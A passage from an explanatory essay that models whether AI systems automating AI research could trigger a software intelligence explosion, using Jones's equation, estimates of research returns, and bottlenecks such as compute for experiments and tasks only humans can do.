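80,000 Hours starts with 10 million AI workers, close to Epoch AI's figure, and projects growth to hundreds of millions. It supposes that these workers deliver three years of AI progress in one. Better algorithms have let the same chips run about three times as many models each year, so three years' worth of progress multiplies the workforce by 27, to 270 million. A year later, doubling the number of chips brings the total to 540 million. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate can't serve as evidence for an intelligence explosion because it already assumes a modest one, with three years of progress in one. The factor of three comes from studies of training, and 80,000 Hours assumes that the computing power needed to run a model falls at a similar rate.

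Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in an earlier forecast, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, not long after AI could do AI research. Together they would do as much work as 10 billion people. He put human thought at about 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day, close to the most generous row of the table.

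The AI workforces that companies report are much smaller. Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two the effective staff of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that by August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. (An agent is an AI system that uses software to work through a task in many steps.) Together, these agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds.

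If each of the 30,000 wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock, they would produce about 260 billion tokens a day. At half a million tokens per researcher-day, that is the work of 520,000 researchers. But METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Half a million extra top researchers should have produced a larger speedup.

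Part of the gap must be idle time, since agents often wait for a program to finish. Another part exists because agents do not yet meet Chan and colleagues' condition of expert-level skill. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that they were not fully autonomous in any area of research Anthropic measured. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog also points out that having AI systems changes which work a company does. People give inexpensive agents jobs they would never have paid a colleague to do, so an hour of agent time may replace much less than an hour of human time.

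A few million AI workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce but a large one to AI research. The world's working population is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, and Epoch AI concludes that a workforce of that size would not cause explosive growth even if AI could fully substitute for people. Frontier AI companies employ only about 10,000 people, so if all 7 million AI workers went into AI research, they would outnumber the present staff by 700 to one. On the explosion view, the process could therefore start with today's supply of chips, while the billions of workers in Patel's version of the accelerating-trend view would require far more chips.

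### Number and speed

The figure of 38 million workers measures work in human-researcher equivalents, not the number of AI copies running. At 100 tokens a second, about 2.2 million copies running around the clock would produce 19 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's eight-hour day is worth half a million tokens, each copy would work almost six times as fast and three times as long, so it would do the work of about 17 people.

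For research, though, 2.2 million fast workers should be better than 38 million slow ones, because a larger group loses more to duplicated work. Economists describe this loss with the exponent λ, the duplication parameter:

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

How much extra researchers speed up progress depends on λ, which Tadepalli (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter" in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, since the square root of 100 is 10.

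Making researchers faster avoids this loss. If every researcher in a group thinks and works a hundred times faster, the group does a century of work in a year. They duplicate no more work than before, because they can still read each other's results before choosing what to do next. A hundredfold speed-up therefore produces up to a hundred times the progress, except where the work has to wait for experiments.

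Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, and say AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. At λ = 0.5, having a tenth as many researchers would cut progress to about a third of today's rate, and having them all work at a tenth of their speed instead would cut it further, to a tenth.

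80,000 Hours imagines a very capable person who thinks sixty times faster than others. Such a worker could finish a forty-hour week in forty minutes and, without sleeping, a 2,000-hour working year in about 33 hours. An AI system would have to write about 1,000 tokens a second to work that fast, by Chan and colleagues' conversion.

No one knows λ for AI research with any confidence. Hyperdimensional considers a company with ten times as many researchers looking for efficiency gains. The gains might come ten times as fast, but this seems unlikely, because human researchers may already be finding most of the practical improvements. They might come only twice as fast, or 20% faster. These cases correspond to λ of 1, 0.3 and 0.08. The table shows how many times faster research would go at these and two other values of λ. The last column roughly corresponds to 20 million AI researchers joining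 a company with 2,000 human ones.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 25 | 630 | 400,000 |

Chan and colleagues get the value of 1.4 by averaging central estimates for three branches of AI research. Taken literally, it means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Solomonoff suspected the same of machines that could fully share their thoughts.

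A better explanation is that the estimates attribute progress to researchers when it had other causes. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and some improvements help only on large machines. The estimates also count only published authors as researchers, which misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Tadepalli restricts λ to values up to 1, and notes that data on past progress can't separate λ from the rate at which ideas get harder to find. So the estimate of 1.4 is a poor guide to what a million extra copies would add.

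There is also no reason to think λ stays the same when a workforce grows ten-thousandfold. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, and that researchers must solve some problems in sequence. If each of a project's ten steps depends on the result of the one before, extra researchers cannot finish it in less time than the ten steps take, but faster researchers can. The figures in the table's last column are therefore probably too high if only the number of workers grows, even where λ is well below 1.

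### More copies, faster copies or a better model

To make each copy of a model run faster, a company has to run fewer copies on each chip, which reduces the total number of tokens the chip produces. This is because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and one reading can serve many copies at once.

When λ is low, a company can give up much of its total token output for speed and still come out ahead. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a company makes its copies four times faster. It breaks even with a sixteenth as many copies, because they would make a quarter of the progress at the original speed, and the fourfold speed makes up for it. Together they write a quarter as many tokens as before, so the company could lose up to three quarters of its token output and be no worse off. This no longer holds once the copies spend most of their time waiting for results.

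Larger models also reduce the number of workers that a given set of chips can run. The computation per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies of a model that uses ten times as many parameters. 80,000 Hours expects the number of workers to rise somewhat over time, but says larger models could make it fall.

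Falling costs, by contrast, could increase the number of AI workers. In a report described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of research work fell equally fast, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many workers of unchanged ability after 22 months. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But a company could instead spend the savings on a better model and keep the same number of workers.

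Whether it makes sense to run fewer copies of a better model depends on how much skill matters relative to the number of copies. In Chan and colleagues' simplest model, a better researcher counts as several ordinary ones. If a new model leaves room for only a tenth as many copies, each copy must then count as ten of the old ones. If skill instead multiplies the progress of the whole group, as speed does, and λ is 0.5, a multiplier of a little more than three is enough. Both comparisons assume that enough ordinary researchers can do whatever an excellent one can.

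Tadepalli thinks this assumption is implausible. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students would have produced his ideas, no number of copies of a mediocre AI system would either. The problem could be worse with copies, because copies of one model are likely to produce similar ideas and make similar mistakes.

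Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. But they conclude that if no number of copies can make up for a lack of skill, a gain in skill would speed up research by more than their model predicts.

Weaker workers can also be useful to a strong one. Hyperdimensional concedes that AI models rarely produce great insights, but questions whether they need to. A brilliant human researcher could give an idea to many automated juniors, who would run far more tests of it than a human team could. In a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety research and shared their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed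 23% of it in a week. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. But the agents could tell which of their attempts had worked because the problem came with a score. Automated juniors would help much less on problems where it takes years of further work to tell whether an idea is good.

Tadepalli's model splits research into many tasks and separates the share that AI can do from the amount of AI labour available for that share. More work on one task can only partly make up for too little work on another, so the tasks that only people can do limit total research capacity. With his preferred value for how well tasks substitute for each other, an unlimited number of AI workers that could do half of the tasks would raise research capacity about sixfold at most. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would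 be about 370-fold. Even if AI could do every task, a company that could afford only as much AI labour as it already had human labour would only double its research capacity.

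## Could AI research speed itself up without more chips?

A company with a fixed supply of chips can still enlarge its AI workforce by finding software that gets more work out of each chip. If the AI workers find that software themselves, the larger workforce can then look for the next improvement. But each improvement is likely to be harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

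Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

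Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, for a total of eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

### Jones's equation

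Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

In AI research, A is the quality of the software, usually meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power yields. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. λ is the duplication parameter, which is below 1 if researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. β, the idea-difficulty parameter, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

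growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, making the software four times as good halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it. Yudkowsky and Solomonoff in effect assumed that β was 0 and λ was 1, which is why their models exploded so quickly. With β above 0 and a fixed number of researchers, growth slows over time. As Ord explains, Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to an exponentially growing population, which supplied ever more researchers.

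If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the human population. It depends on the chips and the software:

L = C·A

where C is the computing power that the company gives to its AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ − β)

With no new chips, C stays the same, so only A can change the growth rate. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Modellers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

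Here r means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

The step from A to L is safest for software that lets AI systems run on less compute. Software can also reduce the compute needed for training, which lets a company train a better model on the same chips and so get better workers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues show that the algebra still works if each gain in skill counts as an equal gain in the number of workers, but they call that assumption "potentially questionable".

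### Speeding up and fading out

Suppose software quality initially takes six months to double, about the pace Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years. Because the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares three cases, with r above 1, below 1 and equal to 1.

| Parameters | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | Time for ten doublings | Infinite at |
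|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 months | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 31 months | 38 months |
| λ = β | 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 months | never |
| λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 months | 6.7 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 100 months | never |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to about 38 months. In the fading case, each takes 1.11 times as long as the last. The software still improves a thousandfold in a little over eight years, but by then its growth rate has fallen to about a third of its initial value.

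The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly it does so. Eth and Davidson leave duplication out of their calculations, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 0.7, each of their doublings takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 11%. With r at 3, each takes 63% as long as the last.

The starting pace matters at least as much in the first year. Every figure in the table shrinks in proportion if the first doubling takes less time, and Eth and Davidson think the sudden arrival of a huge AI workforce might cut it to a month or two. If it takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software then improves about 30-fold in ten months, which would take two and a half years at the recent pace. So a big initial jump in pace could compress years of software progress into months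 even if the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. Conversely, an r slightly above 1 could go unnoticed for years if the initial jump were small.

Steady exponential growth, which the steady-growth view expects for the economy, would require λ and β to be exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest it might still happen if people slowed AI development when it seemed too fast and loosened the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns as COVID rates rose and fell.

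### Diminishing returns

Many sceptics object that research gets harder in one field after another. The standard evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more researchers over time. If AI research is similar, each improvement an AI workforce makes leaves it with a harder problem, and progress should peter out.

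But r already includes diminishing returns, which β measures. In the accelerating case above, β is 0.5, so research gets harder, and the workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for it. An r above 1 means only that the technology doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort.

Computer hardware, which sceptics also cite, is a good example. According to Eth and Davidson, an earlier report by Davidson found that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They think these figures may be somewhat too high. Chan and colleagues add that research spending pays for equipment as well as people, so an r that counts only people would be lower. Still, hardware research could have become much harder while r stayed well above 1. Hardware progress did not explode,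 because better chips did not increase the number of engineers.

Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are strong enough to push β above λ. They are a stronger objection to an explosion that lasts a long time. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, and that it would be 0 at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. They doubt that this limit is only slightly above human level, because humans are probably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. Training the first AI systems that can do all AI research will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests there is a lot of waste to remove.

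This is a good argument that much better software is possible, but it doesn't show that AI workers could keep finding it at an accelerating pace. If the remaining improvements took enormous effort to discover, r could fall below 1 long before the software came near any physical limit. The equation leaves this out because it treats β as a constant. Eth and Davidson defend a roughly constant r by pointing to products such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell smoothly with each doubling of cumulative production over several orders of magnitude. They describe most of their evidence for this pattern in software as speculative or indirect, and say this is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

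### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for AI systems to do the research, because human researchers face the same increase in difficulty. Suppose software has been improving at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers has been growing at a steady percentage rate. Then the extra researchers must be just making up for the extra difficulty. In Jones's equation this means that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so

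r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Eth and Davidson roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. An analysis of many kinds of algorithm found that the typical kind became 28% more efficient per year on large problems. The number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with especially great caution.

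Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, researchers associated with Epoch AI, used a statistical version of the method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), fitting a model of research progress to records of efficiency and research effort. For computer vision, where they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. The central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. This spread suggests that r depends heavily on the kind of problem, and none of these programs is much like a frontier language model.

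Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. Developers also improve AI systems after the main training run, for example with better prompts and tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. That might up to double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4. But because the past improvements all happened while computing power was growing quickly, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. In proportional terms, this range extends as far below 1 as above it, so software alone is about as likely to sustain an acceleration as not.

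The most recent figures come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

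Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from these estimates, and they don't all point the same way:

- Growing computing power, which probably inflates the estimates of λ, would make r too high as well.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low.
- Counting only published authors can distort r in either direction, if the people left out grew in number at a different rate.
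- The estimates measure how cheaply companies can train a model, while the number of AI workers depends on how cheaply they can run one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

The effect of growing computing power is the most serious, because an explosion without new chips would happen with computing power fixed, and the historical data include no such period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that found training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. As a growth rate, the slower figure is less than half the faster one, so if it described progress with fixed chips, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.6. The real correction may well be smaller, since a company with a fixed stock of chips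 could still train models at today's frontier scale. But even a correction of a third would bring most of the central estimates below 1 or close to it.

### How fast and how far?

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level and nothing else slowed progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4.

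1. The gap between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the last.
2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, the software has to double about 8.5 times.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software is currently improving the efficiency of training.
4. Adding up the shrinking doubling times gives about 17 months.

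Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After 17 months, the software is about 360 times as efficient as at the start and is improving ten times as fast. The same curve reaches infinite efficiency at 19 months, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then. The calculation doesn't show whether it would fail before or after the tenfold speed-up.

The figure of 17 months also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is implausibly high for a very large workforce. With r still at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and about three and a half years if λ is 0.5. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of human ones, which would shorten all of these times.

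Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to allow for this uncertainty in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They run the model many times, each time drawing its parameters at random from ranges they consider plausible. They measure progress in years of AI progress at the recent pace, which counts both better software and more computing power, although software alone would have to produce the progress in the explosion. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

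How far the process can go depends on how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that, once AI systems can do all AI research, software efficiency can still rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it reaches its effective limits. The combination of computing power and better algorithms has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress. A simulation that draws a limit below 10¹⁰ cannot produce ten years of progress, however high its r is. The 20% figure therefore depends partly on a guess about the limits of software.

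Davidson and Houlden based this guess on interviews about how AI systems might become more efficient than the human brain. In a LessWrong discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, one of them called it "totally fair" to say that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range could also include limits below a millionfold, which would make small explosions more likely too.

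A company could use a millionfold gain in efficiency to make its AI workers faster and smarter as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden give an example from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a company starts with 30,000 AI researchers who match top human experts and think 30 times as fast. It ends with 30 million who think 120 times as fast. The larger numbers and higher speed account for a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 goes to making each worker smarter. Each would surpass a top human expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses a median one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

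By Davidson and Houlden's measure, Chan and colleagues' scenario looks less extreme than it first appears. Its 360-fold gain in software equals about 2.6 years of progress at the recent pace and takes 17 months, so progress averages less than twice that pace. The tenfold speed-up becomes an explosion only if r stays above 1 for at least several more factors of ten afterwards.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

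The condition r > 1 applies once AI systems do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. In their model, this depends on the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It plays the role of r, but effort includes computing power as well as people.
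- the number of points that better algorithms add to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- the percentage by which one more ECI point raises the company's research effort.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Under full automation, as in the equations above, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so the last two numbers multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1 again.

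Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate from data on past models that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number. The loop then weakens unless each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

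Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, which Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

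The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. They also warn that research output rises by less than people's productivity, because research also takes computing power. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has that weight in research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

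But the 15% threshold could also be too high. It depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate by Ho of tenfold a year for the whole of AI software. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

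Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

An average over 16 points can also understate the value of the most recent ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of an extra point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold.

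## What could hold the loop back?

In Jones's equation, progress depends only on the number of researchers and on how hard the next idea is to find. But AI research also requires chips for experiments, training data, time to train each new model, and work that AI systems can't yet do. If any of these stays scarce while the AI workforce grows, the loop could fade out even with r above 1.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

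In Tadepalli's model, even an unlimited AI workforce has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. Automating more of the tasks shortens the wait, but unless the AI systems also need less computing power to run, the same chips get less done on each task.

An acceleration without new chips therefore requires two kinds of progress. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, must rise fast enough, and so must efficiency, the amount of work that AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. He measures each with a ratio similar to r:

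efficiency returns = growth rate of AI work per unit of compute / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. In his model, progress accelerates without limit only if both ratios are above 1.

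To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four studies of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. He gives half the weight to a study of the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI workers a company can have. The weighted average is an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, measured largely since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency rate by the logarithm of the staff rate gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli concedes that the two rates come from different periods. Three of the efficiency studies cover roughly a decade from 2012, and the fourth covers April 2024 to November 2025.

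Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Given how working hours are spread across METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software rather than to bigger training runs. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

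He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. In 49% of them, both ratios were above 1, so progress exploded. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. Progress exploded in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

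The capability figure is uncertain. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took skilled people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks that took more than one hour, his measure of how quickly a longer horizon automates the remaining work falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike choosing which research question to pursue. If a few tasks like choosing a question can't be automated, the share of work that only humans can do will stop shrinking however long the horizon gets.

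But efficiency could still be the bigger obstacle even if some of this is true. If σ were 0, capability returns would still be about 1.35. If the estimate from the shorter tasks were also right, they would fall below 1, to about 0.5.

The simulations leave out several things that could change the result. An AI system with better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient worker, although it might have ideas that people would never have had. The model also never reaches full automation and doesn't include the chips used for experiments.

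### Improvements out of reach

In Tadepalli's model, an AI system that can do a task can go on doing it for one improvement after another. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider what happens if the improvements within its reach run out. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every branch. After an amount x of human effort and y of agent effort,

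share of apples left = h·e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h)·e^(−px)

where h is the share within the agents' reach, and p and q are the rates at which people and agents find apples. More agent effort shrinks only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples, and people find half of the remaining apples each year. A huge number of agents would quickly find their 40%, leaving 60%. People would still halve what remains each year, to 30% after one year and 15% after two. The agents would have moved progress forward by about nine months, but only once. Doubling their number would add almost nothing, because they can all reach the same apples.

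Each new generation of agents can find harder improvements than the last, so progress comes in a burst with each new model. The process becomes self-sustaining only if each burst leads to a larger one. This means that doubling the agents' time horizon has to let them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether it does depends on how many fairly simple improvements people have missed.

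Cunningham and Shetty present evidence that agents find real but shallow improvements. In a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new method of adjusting the model's parameters that was invented by humans, saved 21%. AI systems saved about 1.2% by replacing slow code with a faster library and about 0.9% by merging two operations. Karpathy had an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. He had missed all of them, but did not consider them ground-breaking.

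This evidence is from before April 2026, and companies have released much more capable AI models since. Cunningham and Shetty's model also assumes a fixed tree, though they acknowledge that a deep discovery creates new opportunities for shallow ones. For example, after someone invents a new type of AI model, agents can spend months tuning it. An AI system that made such a discovery even occasionally would keep many less original agents busy.

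### Chips for experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could propose far more ideas than they could test. But better researchers might need fewer tests, because they would choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Whether better thinking can replace experiments depends on another elasticity of substitution, between research computing power and research labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an acceleration would require in either case if the supply of chips were fixed.

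| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace compute) | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with compute given two thirds of the weight | r above 3 |
| Below 1 (labour needs compute) | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The middle row's weight of two thirds is the share of research spending that goes to compute, as estimated by Ho and Whitfill and cited by Tadepalli. The bottom row effectively rules out an explosion, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers alone would already have caused one.

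Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. The data covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily use compute in place of researchers, they should buy much more of it per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, compute per employee at these companies rose by about 2.6% (an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34), so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

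But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models rather than raw computing power. Those models have grown so much that such experiments have become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growth of training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

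The two results differ because they rest on different interpretations of the same spending. In both cases, companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were replacing labour with it. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that they had to keep buying them because they had no substitute.

The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments in their data is therefore constant by assumption. Their second analysis also uses training compute to explain a quantity they calculated from training compute. After accounting for training compute, prices can explain only differences in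 the number of staff.

The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed the same at every company, but nobody has shown that it did.

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can test ideas on small models. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed advantage of this kind raises the ceiling on research effort and does not remove it. The case for an explosion without new chips therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers can keep getting better at predicting how a large model will behave from smaller and smaller trials.

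### Algorithms that need bigger training runs

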